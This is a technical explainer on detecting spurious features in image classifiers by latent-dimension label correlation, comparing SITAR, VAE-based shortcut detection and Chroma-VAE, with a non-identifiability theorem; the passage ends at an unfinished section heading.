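# Label correlation as an unsupervised signal for spurious latent features: when it works and when it misleads

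## Spurious features, label correlation and the assumption that links them

A spurious feature, or shortcut, is an input feature that predicts the class label in a model's training data but does not predict it reliably when the model is used. A core feature defines the task and keeps its relation to the label when the data distribution changes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a neural network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Such a network relies on the landscape, which is a shortcut, instead of the animal's shape, which is the core feature, and it fails on a cow on a beach. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024),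 a survey, cites pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays instead of signs of the disease.

Many remedies require somebody to name the shortcut in advance. Some methods try to avoid this by computing how strongly each coordinate of a model's internal representation correlates with the class label, then treating the most correlated coordinates as shortcuts. This takes little computation and needs no labels beyond those already used for training. But it assumes that shortcuts correlate with labels more strongly than core features do, which isn't always true.

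### Ordinary training and its worst group

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a classifier. Given n training examples with inputs x and labels y, it finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ). This loss doesn't depend on why a prediction is correct, so a model can reduce it by using the landscape in an image as well as the animal. According to Ye and colleagues, ERM favours a spurious attribute when the attribute is strongly correlated with the label and relatively easy to learn. Label correlation doesn't measure how easy the attribute is to learn.

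To make the failure visible, researchers divide the data into groups, one for each combination of class and spurious attribute, so two animals and two landscapes give four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) explains that this measure indicates how well a model does where the correlation between label and attribute does not hold. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained ERM models that had an average test accuracy of 97.3% on bird photographs and 94.8% on celebrity faces. Their worst-group test accuracies were 60.0% and 41.1%, even though the models had fitted the training examples in those groups almost perfectly.

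As a remedy, Sagawa and colleagues propose group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Combined with early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0% on the birds and 88.3% on the faces. It requires a group annotation on every training example, which records the example's spurious attribute as well as its class. Somebody has to suspect the shortcut, decide how to record it and then annotate the whole training set, which for the faces means 162,770 images. The annotations need not be perfect. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with the related attribute "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, group DRO still reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM under the same strong regularisation. But someone would have to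 suspect gender already to choose lipstick as a substitute for it.

A method can train without group annotations and still need them to choose its training settings. Developers commonly choose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still does, and computing that accuracy requires group annotations for the validation set.

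A cow on sand is a shortcut-conflicting example, meaning a training example in which the spurious feature points to the wrong class. Several debiasing methods give such examples more weight, often identifying them as the ones a first model gets wrong. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, object that a training set may contain none, for instance when medical images come from several hospitals with different acquisition protocols. There is then nothing to reweight, which is why a signal that comes from the representation itself is appealing.

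### Latent dimensions and disentanglement

A latent dimension is one coordinate of the internal representation a model computes from an input. If a network turns each photograph into a list of 32 numbers, it has 32 latent dimensions, and each number is the photograph's value on one of them.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns such a list without class labels. An encoder network maps the image to the numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. Training penalises a poor reconstruction, and it also pulls the encoder's output towards a standard normal distribution in which all dimensions are independent. The beta-VAE, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, introduced, multiplies that pull by a factor β:

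loss = reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over latent values z for an image x, p(z) is the standard normal distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much q(z|x) differs from p(z). With β = 1, this is the ordinary VAE. A larger β reduces the information that the latent dimensions carry about the image, and the reconstructions tend to get worse.

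In return, researchers hope to get disentanglement, meaning that each latent dimension encodes one factor of variation, such as colour or shape. Higgins and colleagues give the example of apples that vary independently in colour and size. If shape, colour and size are encoded in separate dimensions, a classifier that relies on shape works equally well for small green apples and big red ones. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) showed the effect on a toy dataset, a blurred dot on a black canvas that varies only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latent dimensions, while a beta-VAE with β = 150 used two.

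Factors are harder to separate in real images, and researchers don't fully agree on what counts as success. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) notes the lack of a common definition and settles for statistical independence between dimensions, but Higgins and colleagues point out that independent dimensions need not match anything a person would recognise as a factor. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023), factors end up mixed when β is too low or too high, or when the model has too few dimensions. One of the dimensions that Higgins and colleagues present as discoveries on celebrity faces runs from an elderly man to a younger woman, so it mixes age and gender. A dimension's correlation with the label is informative about gender only if the dimension encodes gender and little else.

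### Measuring correlation with the label

Pearson's correlation coefficient between two quantities a and b is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

Corr(a, b) = Cov(a, b) / (√Var(a) · √Var(b))

The Pearson correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. Label correlation is the absolute value of this coefficient between a feature, or a latent dimension, and the class label over the training data. It ignores the sign, which depends only on which class was numbered 0.

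If a two-valued feature and a two-class label are each coded as −1 and +1, and both values of each are equally common, then both have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation is the average of their product. The product is +1 when feature and label agree, which happens with probability q, and −1 otherwise, so the correlation is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. The correlation is 0 when the feature agrees with the label 50% of the time, 0.5 at 75% agreement, and 0.8 at 90%.

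This derivation relies on balanced data. Suppose that 90% of examples belong to one class, and that a feature unrelated to the label takes the value matching that class 90% of the time. The feature and label agree on 82% of examples (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) by chance alone. The formula would give a correlation of 0.64, but the true correlation is zero. Most real datasets are unbalanced, so their agreement rates do not translate directly into correlations.

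### Three recurring datasets

**ColorMNIST** is a coloured version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green to match its resulting label, but swapped the colour for 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test environment, where the relation between colour and label is therefore reversed. An environment is a part of the data within which this relation is fixed. Digit shape is the core feature and colour is the shortcut. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. The same training on greyscale images gave 73.0% in the test, close to the 75% limit that the flipped labels set for a classifier using only shape.

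Colour is more predictive than shape in ColorMNIST because its designers chose to flip some of the labels. The classes are close to balanced, so with these flips shape has a label correlation of about 0.5. Colour has a correlation of 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other. Pal and colleagues use a single training set with 10% exceptions, so their comparison is 0.8 for colour against 0.5 for shape. Without the flips, shape would agree with every label and have a correlation of 1, which no colour scheme with exceptions could match.

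The order of the two correlations is easily reversed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the dataset to two bits, one for digit and one for colour, and describes each environment by the two bits' flip rates. In the training environments, the digit's rate is 0.25 and colour's is 0.1 or 0.2. A flip rate f gives a correlation of 1 − 2f with the label, so the digit's correlation is 0.5 and colour's is 0.8 or 0.6. If the digit's rate were 0.1 and colour's 0.2, the digit would have the higher correlation, 0.8 against 0.6, even though colour would be just as unreliable as before.

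**Waterbirds** comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The classes are waterbird and landbird, and the shortcut is the background, water or land. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 show waterbirds on water, 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so the rare combinations are common enough to measure. Some of the original labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* also reports results on a corrected version.

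**CelebA** is a collection of celebrity faces. The usual task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, with gender as the shortcut. Nobody engineered the group proportions. The training set has 71,629 images of non-blond women, 66,874 of non-blond men, 22,880 of blond women and 1,387 of blond men. About 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, so "male" is a strong sign of non-blond hair, but "female" is a rather poor sign of blond hair.

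### The ordering assumption

The ordering assumption holds that spurious features have higher label correlation than core features. Pal and colleagues state it as the "core hypothesis" of SITAR, a debiasing method that makes a classifier less sensitive to the latent dimensions most correlated with the label. Their version concerns disentangled representations, in which they expect the dimensions that encode shortcuts to correlate with labels more strongly than the dimensions that encode core features. It bundles together claims of rising strength:

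1. Spurious features correlate with the label in the training data.
2. They correlate with it more strongly than core features do.
3. The latent dimension with the highest label correlation is therefore a spurious one.

Hardly anyone would dispute that shortcuts correlate with the label, since a feature with no statistical relation to it would be of no use in training. (Even this needs a small caveat. Pearson's coefficient registers only straight-line relations, and a usable shortcut could have another shape.)

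Whether shortcuts correlate *more strongly* with the label than core features do has to be tested on each dataset. ColorMNIST can't help settle the question because its labels were flipped deliberately. Waterbirds gives reason to doubt the assumption even before any measurement. The bird's species determines the label, so a perfect reading of the bird would match every label, apart from labeling errors, while the background disagrees with one label in twenty. The assumption could still hold for the features a model actually extracts, since no model reads the bird perfectly, but it would then be a claim about the representation rather than the data.

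The conclusion about the top-ranked latent dimension needs further premises. Dimensions have to correspond to features, which is why Pal and colleagues make disentanglement part of the hypothesis. The dataset also has to contain a shortcut, because otherwise the top-ranked dimension will be a core feature. If there are two shortcuts, the stronger may rank first while the weaker ranks below the core features, where a search from the top would miss it.

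### What "spurious" means in formal definitions

A feature is called spurious because its correlation with the label is unstable, and that correlation may be strong or weak. For Arjovsky and colleagues, a correlation is spurious "when we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it held in the past. Ye and colleagues likewise call features spurious because their relation to the label tends to change when the data distribution shifts. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026), which studies models that choose between optimisation algorithms, puts the idea in terms of conditional independence. During training, the spurious part of the input carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but during deployment it carries none. The definition doesn't specify how much information it must carry in training, so a little is enough.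 In the notation of *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (2024), the core feature's flip rate is a constant α, while the spurious feature's rate, βᵉ, varies with the environment e and may be higher or lower than α.

An example from Arjovsky and colleagues allows a direct check of this assumption, though its target is a number and not a class. A variable X₁ causes the target Y, and Y causes X₂. X₁ has variance σ², which differs between environments. Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Regressing Y on X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. Regressing Y on X₂ gives σ²/(σ² + ½), which changes with the environment, so X₂ is the spurious variable. The correlation between X₁ and Y is 1/√2, about 0.71, for every σ². The correlation between X₂ and Y is √(2σ²/(2σ² + 1)), which is 0.98 at σ² = 10, one of the two training values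 in the original example, and 0.41 at σ² = 0.1. The spurious variable therefore has the higher correlation with Y when σ² is above ½ and the lower one when σ² is below ½.

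## How methods pick out latent dimensions by label correlation

SITAR, by Pal and colleagues, builds the ordering assumption into training. It trains a beta-VAE and a small classifier together and uses label correlation to decide which latent dimensions count as shortcuts. An earlier method, shortcut detection with VAEs, ranks dimensions in a similar way, but a person decides which ones are shortcuts. Another method, Chroma-VAE, sets aside part of the latent space before training and relies on the shortcut ending up there, without computing any correlations.

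### The steps of SITAR

For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for every latent dimension j, and SITAR draws the latent value zⱼ from the normal distribution they define. Each training step uses a mini-batch, a small random part of the training set, and goes as follows:

1. Compute the score vⱼ = |Corr(μⱼ, y)| for each dimension over the mini-batch.
2. Make a noisy copy of the latent values, z̄ⱼ = zⱼ + α · vⱼ · eⱼ, where eⱼ is fresh standard normal noise and α sets the overall strength.
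3. Run the classifier f on the clean values z and on the noisy values z̄.
4. Update the encoder, decoder and classifier to reduce the total loss.

The total loss has three parts:

loss = VAE loss + CE(f(z̄), y) + λ · ‖f(z) − f(z̄)‖²

The first part of the loss is the VAE loss, which is the same as in an ordinary beta-VAE. The second is the prediction loss, which uses cross-entropy (CE), the standard classification loss, to measure how well the classifier predicts the label from the noisy values. The third is the consistency loss, which penalises any difference between the classifier's raw class scores on the clean and noisy values.

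At test time, SITAR feeds the means μ to the classifier without adding noise and predicts the class with the highest score. The shortcut is therefore still in the classifier's input, so the method works only if the classifier has learned to ignore it.

Each score is only a rough estimate of label correlation because it comes from a single mini-batch. With batches of 128, which Pal and colleagues use for pretrained networks, a dimension unrelated to the label scores about 0.07 on average by chance. This is small compared with the 0.72 they measured for the colour dimension on ColorMNIST. The score also includes a correction for class imbalance. Training treats the scores as constants, so the encoder gets no gradient for reducing the noise by lowering a dimension's correlation.

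The labels still influence the encoder, because the classifier's losses train it along with the VAE loss. The 0.72 comes from a beta-VAE that Pal and colleagues trained without labels, so that model's representation differs somewhat from SITAR's.

### Why correlated dimensions get a larger penalty

The effect of the noise is easiest to see when the noise is small. Let Jⱼ be the derivative of the classifier's class scores with respect to zⱼ, so that a large ‖Jⱼ‖ means the scores react strongly to that dimension. To first order, the noise changes the scores by

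f(z̄) − f(z) ≈ α Σⱼ vⱼ eⱼ Jⱼ

The consistency loss takes the squared length of this change and averages it over the noise. The eⱼ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so products of noise from different dimensions average to zero and only the squares remain:

average of ‖f(z̄) − f(z)‖² ≈ α² Σⱼ vⱼ² ‖Jⱼ‖²

The prediction loss needs an expansion to second order. Its first-order part averages to zero, because the noise pushes the scores up as often as down. The second-order part contains H, the matrix of second derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the class scores. Adding the two losses gives the theorem that Pal and colleagues state:

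classifier loss ≈ CE(f(z), y) + α² Σⱼ vⱼ² · [½ JⱼᵀHJⱼ + λ‖Jⱼ‖²]

For small noise, SITAR behaves like ordinary training plus a penalty on the classifier's sensitivity to each dimension, weighted by α²vⱼ². A dimension with twice the label correlation gets four times the weight. On ColorMNIST, where colour has a label correlation of 0.8 and shape 0.5, a pure colour dimension would get about two and a half times the weight of a pure shape dimension.

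The proof by Pal and colleagues omits a term. The first-order part of the prediction loss averages to exactly zero only if the classifier is linear near z. A curved classifier adds a term of order α², the same order as the penalty. This term is small wherever the classifier confidently predicts the correct label, so omitting it probably doesn't change the overall conclusion.

A linear model shows what such a penalty does to the classifier's weights. Suppose the latent dimensions are uncorrelated with each other and have variance 1, and the model minimises squared error. Without a penalty, the best weight for a dimension is its correlation r with the label. If the penalty on the squared weight is c · r², the best weight becomes

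w = r / (1 + c · r²)

With c = 10, the value of α²λ in the ColorMNIST experiments, a dimension with a label correlation of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.11 and one with a correlation of 0.5 gets 0.14, so the stronger predictor gets the smaller weight. Even a dimension with a correlation of only 0.1 gets 0.09, almost as much as the strongest one. This helps SITAR when the dimension with the 0.8 correlation encodes colour. If that dimension encodes the core feature and the 0.5 dimension encodes a shortcut, the same formula shifts the model towards the shortcut.

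This reversal requires the correlation weighting. When Pal and colleagues set every vⱼ to 1, which adds equal noise to all dimensions, accuracy on ColorMNIST with reversed colours stayed near that of ERM. The linear model gives the same result, because an equal penalty shrinks every weight by the same factor and the strongest predictor keeps the largest weight.

### Removing the consistency loss

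Pal and colleagues also varied λ on ColorMNIST, with α = 1 and β = 2. At λ = 0, which removes the consistency loss, SITAR did no better than ERM, with roughly 10% accuracy on reversed colours. Values of 0.01 and 0.1 helped a little, and values from 1 to 10 brought accuracy close to the 75% limit for a classifier that uses only shape. They conclude that the consistency loss is what suppresses the shortcut.

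This does not fit the theorem well, because setting λ to zero removes only the second term in the brackets. The penalty ½JⱼᵀHJⱼ remains and is still largest for the dimensions with high correlation.

This is partly because the remaining penalty is small. With two classes, it is at most ¼‖Jⱼ‖², and it reaches that value only when the classifier gives both classes equal probability. At λ = 10, the consistency part is therefore at least 40 times larger. The remaining penalty also shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. At 90% confidence, which is what colour alone justifies in the ColorMNIST training set, it is at most 0.09‖Jⱼ‖².

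The theorem also assumes small noise, and α = 1 is not small for a latent dimension whose values spread over a range of about 1, so a direct calculation is more useful. If the colour dimension is −1 for green and +1 for red, and SITAR adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.72, the classifier can still identify the colour correctly about 92% of the time. Colour matches the label 90% of the time, so the noisy colour predicts the label with about 83% accuracy, compared with at most 75% for shape. Minimising only the prediction loss therefore still favours using colour.

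On these numbers, the shortcut dimensions remain informative even at the strongest noise setting Pal and colleagues used, although they describe the noise as making those dimensions uninformative and so forcing the model to find other signals. For CelebA and Waterbirds images they set α to 0.1 and 0.01, so the noise hides even less. The consistency loss instead penalizes the classifier directly for reacting to the noisy dimension, whether or not that dimension remains useful.

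### Leaving the decision to a person

In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues use a beta-VAE to find shortcuts in a dataset, not to train a robust classifier. They train it without labels, then pass every image through the encoder and record the mean it outputs for each latent dimension. They rank the dimensions in two ways.

The first ranking scores each dimension by how much its values differ between classes. The score is the largest Wasserstein distance between the dimension's value distributions in any two classes. This distance is the average amount that the values in one distribution have to move to match the other. It picks up some relations that Pearson's coefficient misses. For example, if one class always has the value 0 and the other is split evenly between −1 and +1, the correlation is zero but the Wasserstein distance is 1. Taking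 the largest distance over pairs also suits tasks with three or more classes, where Pearson's coefficient depends on how the classes are numbered.

For the second ranking, they freeze the encoder, train a single linear layer on top of it to predict the class, and add up the absolute weights attached to each dimension:

predictiveness of zⱼ = Σ_c |θⱼc|

Here θⱼc is the weight from dimension j to class c. The layer fits all the weights jointly, so a dimension can receive a small weight because another one already supplies the same information, but this redundancy doesn't change the dimension's correlation with the label.

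Neither ranking identifies a shortcut by itself. Müller and colleagues treat a large separation between classes as necessary but not sufficient for a shortcut, so they show the leading dimensions to a human judge. Across their six datasets, the judge had to look at no more than three dimensions per ranking to find the shortcut.

The judge looks at a latent traversal to see what a dimension encodes. The encoder turns an image into latent values, and the decoder reconstructs the image several times while one value moves from its lowest to its highest in the dataset and the others stay fixed. For a dataset of lemon photographs, moving one dimension changed the zoom. Close-ups were correlated with the class "bad quality" and more distant shots with "good quality", a shortcut that Müller and colleagues believe had not been reported before. They also display the real photographs with the lowest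 and highest values on the dimension, as a check that doesn't depend on how well the decoder reconstructs images.

Traversals can show shortcuts that heatmaps miss. A heatmap marks the parts of an image that drive a classifier's output, which can reveal a shortcut like a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. On CelebA, however, the traversal of one latent dimension pointed to gender, while the heatmaps only highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes.

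Müller and colleagues argue that there is a reason in principle to involve a person. A model learns from statistical relations in its dataset and has hardly any other knowledge of the world, which may be needed to tell a valid correlation from a spurious one. In the lemon example, brown patches and close-up framing both predict bad quality. A person who has bought lemons knows that the patches are part of the fruit and the framing isn't, but the class labels don't include that information.

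*FiLoRA* (2026), which introduces a method for controlling which features a model relies on, also found that a substantial fraction of the feature groups most strongly associated with labels were mostly spurious, and that the association alone did not separate them from useful signals. Automating the decision about which features are spurious tends to require labels again. In SHIFT, a method for language models, a human evaluator chooses which latent features to delete. The automated version in *SAEBench* (2025) chooses them with a classifier trained to predict the spurious attribute, such as gender, so someone has to name and label that attribute.

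### The case for doing without a judge

Pal and colleagues consider the reliance on human inspection a weakness of shortcut detection with VAEs. They rely instead on the ordering assumption, because they consider shortcuts simpler than core features. If this assumption holds, label correlation can replace human inspection. SITAR also scales its noise continuously, so it doesn't have to classify each dimension as a shortcut or not.

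Manual inspection would also be impractical for SITAR. Müller and colleagues inspect a VAE after training, but SITAR's representation changes throughout training, and the method recomputes its scores for every mini-batch.

But scoring dimensions by label correlation saves only a modest amount of human effort, since looking at a few traversals per dataset is already far less work than annotating every training example. Pal and colleagues also looked at traversals themselves to check that their score had found the right dimensions. On ColorMNIST the top-scoring dimension changed the colour and largely preserved the digit's shape, and on CelebA it mainly changed apparent gender. They could recognise these as shortcuts because they already knew the task. Someone applying SITAR to a dataset with an unknown shortcut can't check it this way, and that is where an unsupervised method would be most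 useful.

### Chroma-VAE and the cost of encoding a feature

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, divide the latent dimensions into two groups, z₁ and z₂, before training. On ColorMNIST they used 32 dimensions and gave a quarter of them to z₁. Training then has two stages:

1. Train a VAE together with a classifier. The decoder rebuilds the image from z₁ and z₂, but the classifier sees only z₁.
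2. Freeze the encoder, discard the first classifier, and train a new one on z₂ alone.

In the first stage, the classification loss reaches the encoder only through z₁, so the information that best predicts the labels should end up there. The decoder also needs the rest of the image, which should end up in z₂. If z₁ has absorbed the shortcut and little else, the second classifier has to rely on core features.

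The result depends on what z₁ absorbs first. Yang and colleagues argue that a network with limited capacity is more likely to learn features that predict the label and take little information to encode, and that shortcuts tend to fit this description. To test this, they added a 10-by-10-pixel blue patch to 90% of the blond faces in CelebA and trained a classifier for blond hair. A separate decoder, trained to reconstruct the images from the classifier's hidden layer, reproduced the patch sharply but produced much the same face for every image that had the patch. Classifiers with a narrower hidden layer focused more on the patch.

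The same experiment shows how this premise differs from the ordering assumption. Hair colour defines the label, as species does in Waterbirds, while the patch was missing from one blond face in ten. Ranking the two features by their correlation with the label in the data would therefore have put hair colour, the core feature, first. The classifier still favoured the patch, presumably because a patch is much easier to encode than hair.

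One premise can also fail without the other. A shortcut might correlate strongly with the label and still take a lot of information to encode. Yang and colleagues name the backgrounds in Waterbirds as a likely case, since a whole landscape may not fit into a small part of the latent space. The premises also overlap, because a feature that takes little information to encode doesn't help unless it predicts the label. Chroma-VAE does better when the shortcut correlates more strongly with the label.

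Chroma-VAE needs only a workable split between the two groups of dimensions, not a single factor in each dimension. Raising β above 1, which should improve disentanglement, worsened its results on ColorMNIST. Yang and colleagues suspect that colour and digit can't be separated this way because both correlate with the label and therefore with each other. The same entanglement affects SITAR, which does need each dimension to encode a single factor.

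### Does Chroma-VAE remove the shortcut?

Pal and colleagues report that Chroma-VAE's robustness largely disappears when the second classifier is a logistic regression or a small neural network. Yang and colleagues got their best ColorMNIST result with a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by a vote among the training images closest to it in latent space. Pal and colleagues argue that z₂ still contains the shortcut at a smaller scale, and that the k-nearest-neighbour classifier happens to be insensitive to it.

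Suppose z₂ has one coordinate for digit shape with a spread of 1 and another for colour with a spread of 0.01. The distance between two images depends almost entirely on shape, so the nearest neighbours will mostly share the digit and may differ in colour. A logistic regression can still make full use of colour, because it can multiply that coordinate by 100 to make up for the smaller spread.

Pal and colleagues propose a competing method, but a measurement by Yang and colleagues is consistent with their criticism. Yang and colleagues flipped the colour of every training image and recorded how far each latent mean moved. The dimensions in z₂ moved less than those in z₁, as expected if z₂ still encoded colour at a smaller scale. Yang and colleagues present the free choice of second classifier as an advantage of Chroma-VAE, and say that simple ones such as nearest neighbours can do better on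 small datasets. If Pal and colleagues are right, the choice of classifier is much narrower.

### When the selected dimension encodes a core feature

In SITAR, a core dimension with a high score gets noise and a sensitivity penalty, but it stays in the input. The classifier can still use it if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty, so a moderate mistake may do limited damage. The mistake goes unnoticed, though, because the loss doesn't show whether the classifier has learned to ignore colour or shape.

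In shortcut detection, a person looks at the traversal and rejects the candidate if the dimension changes a valid feature, such as hair colour in a hair-colour task. This happens before anyone changes a classifier, so a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. The person can still be wrong, for example when one dimension mixes two features. In the COVID-19 X-rays that Müller and colleagues examined, moving one dimension changed both the patient's position and the appearance of the lungs. They recognised the position as a shortcut, but a less experienced judge might have noticed only the lungs and accepted the dimension as valid.

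Chroma-VAE's mistake is the most drastic because it discards z₁. If z₁ has encoded the core feature, the second classifier never receives it, and more training cannot recover it. Yang and colleagues saw this on ColorMNIST when they made z₁ too large and it encoded the digit as well as the colour. Even with good settings, the second classifier in the blue-patch experiment performed worse than one trained on images without patches, and they infer that z₁ had also encoded some useful features.

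### Group annotations and the choice of settings

None of these methods uses group annotations to select dimensions, but the annotations can still be used to choose settings. SITAR has three main settings, α, β and λ. In their experiments on pretrained representations, Pal and colleagues trained the beta-VAE on the output of an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then chose between models by worst-group accuracy on held-out validation data, following the protocol of the methods they compared against. Those results therefore depend on group annotations, even though the scores vⱼ don't.

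For models trained directly on pixels, the SITAR experiments used class-balanced validation accuracy, which requires only class labels. But the CelebA and Waterbirds validation sets in these experiments contained no examples where the shortcut conflicted with the label. A classifier that used only the background could score 100% on such a Waterbirds set, so high validation accuracy is no evidence that SITAR has suppressed the shortcut.

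Kumar (2026) points out in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that methods which look for shortcut-conflicting examples early in training also typically depend on group-labelled validation data to decide when to look. Yang and colleagues concede that Chroma-VAE technically needs such data too, though they found that using average accuracy instead was usually good enough. When the shortcut is known in advance, they suggest replacing z₁ or z₂ with random noise, decoding the result and checking by eye that the shortcut has ended up in z₁.

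Müller and colleagues avoid group annotations at this stage by tuning only the VAE. They start with 32 dimensions and β = 1, and use fewer dimensions if some hardly vary across the dataset. Then they look for the highest β at which every dimension still has a variance close to that of the standard normal distribution. The chosen β ranged from 1.25 for audio recordings to 10 for CelebA.

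## Theory: what training data alone can say about which feature is spurious

SITAR, shortcut detection with VAEs and Chroma-VAE all compute their results from inputs and class labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone can't determine which feature is spurious, because the same training data can come from a process in which a feature is core or from one in which it is spurious. Any method that tells the two apart therefore relies on an assumption or extra information.

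### Two processes that produce the same data

Their counterexample has a label Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, each equal to 0 or 1. The data come from two environments of equal size, but nobody recorded which environment each example came from. Two different processes could have produced this data.

In process A, X₁ is the core feature. A fair coin flip determines X₁, and the label equals X₁ 75% of the time in both environments. X₂ then copies the label 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, so X₂ is spurious. In process B, X₂ is the core feature and X₁ is spurious. A fair coin flip determines X₂, the label equals X₂ 85% of the time in both environments, and X₁ then copies the label 80% of the time in the first and 70% in the second.

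| | X₁ equals the label | X₂ equals the label |
|---|---|---|
| Process A, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Process A, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Process A, pooled | 75% | 85% |
| Process B, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Process B, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Process B, pooled | 75% | 85% |

Equal averages are not enough on their own, because the data also show how often both features are right together. In process A, this happens with probability 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 in the first environment and 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 in the second, which averages to 0.6375. In process B, the probabilities are 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 and 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595, which also average to 0.6375. Both averages equal 0.75 × 0.85. In both processes, only X₁ is right in 11.25% of examples, only X₂ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

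The label correlation, 2q − 1, is 0.5 for X₁ and 0.7 for X₂ in both processes. Under the ordering assumption, X₂ is therefore the shortcut in both, which is right for process A and wrong for process B. The opposite rule, that the weaker feature is the shortcut, fails on process A.

Someone who knows the environments can tell the processes apart. In process A, X₁'s correlation with the label stays at 0.5 while X₂'s rises from 0.6 to 0.8. In process B, X₂'s stays at 0.7 while X₁'s falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Pooling the data averages these differences away.

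### The general theorem

Theorem 1 in *ZIN* generalizes this example. Lin and colleagues count a feature as core if it directly causes the label. For any pooled distribution of inputs and labels that arises from some set of core and spurious features, another process generates exactly the same distribution with a different set of core features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process.

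The proof uses the fact that a joint distribution factorises in any order. With C for the core feature and S for the spurious one,

P(C) · P(Y|C) · P(S|Y, C) = P(S) · P(Y|S) · P(C|Y, S)

The left side describes a process that draws the core feature first, then a label that depends on it, then the spurious feature. On the right side, the process starts from the spurious feature, which now causes the label. Every step on the right is possible because putting a random number between 0 and 1 through the inverse of the conditional cumulative distribution function gives a draw from the required distribution. If there are several core features, the proof exchanges only one of them.

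If two processes give inputs and labels the same joint distribution, any statistic computed from the training data has the same distribution under both, so it can't indicate which process produced the data. This applies to label correlation, the Wasserstein distances used in shortcut detection, and the loss of a trained network. It also applies to latent dimensions, because the encoder learns from the same data. A larger dataset doesn't help, because it only makes estimates of the same quantities more precise.

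The theorem implies that whether label correlation picks the right feature depends on a fact outside the training data, which the human judge in shortcut detection can supply. It doesn't imply that label correlation usually picks the wrong feature.

A network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to use some features over others, can also distinguish two features when the training data cannot. The two bits in the counterexample are interchangeable, but colour and shape in an image are not, and one may be easier for a network to use. Lin and colleagues believe such biases explain why existing methods do well on the benchmarks chosen to test them, and they want researchers to state these biases explicitly.

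### ColorMNIST with the roles exchanged

ColorMNIST follows process A, with digit shape as X₁ and colour as X₂. Lin and colleagues built a counterpart, MCOLOR, that follows process B. Its images are also coloured digits, but colour determines the label, apart from 15% noise, and shape is the spurious feature. In each dataset's test environment, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

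They compared ERM with three methods meant to resist shortcuts. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM; Arjovsky and colleagues) is given the environments and looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Learning from failure (LfF) trains a biased network and gives more weight to the examples that network gets wrong. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) proposed EIIL, which tries to infer the environments from the data.

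| Method | Receives environments | ColorMNIST test accuracy | MCOLOR test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the core feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM does well on both ColorMNIST and MCOLOR. ERM and LfF rely on colour in both datasets, so they fail on ColorMNIST and do well on MCOLOR. EIIL relies on shape in both, so it does well on ColorMNIST and fails on MCOLOR. A researcher who had tested only on ColorMNIST would have concluded that EIIL solves the problem without environments.

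The training accuracies do not indicate which feature is spurious. ERM reached 86.4% on ColorMNIST and 86.3% on MCOLOR, LfF reached 76.7% and 76.6%, and EIIL reached 72.5% and 74.0%. The theory predicts such similar accuracies for methods that use only the pooled data. IRM, which uses more information, reached 71.4% and 84.9%.

### How EIIL depends on the ordering assumption

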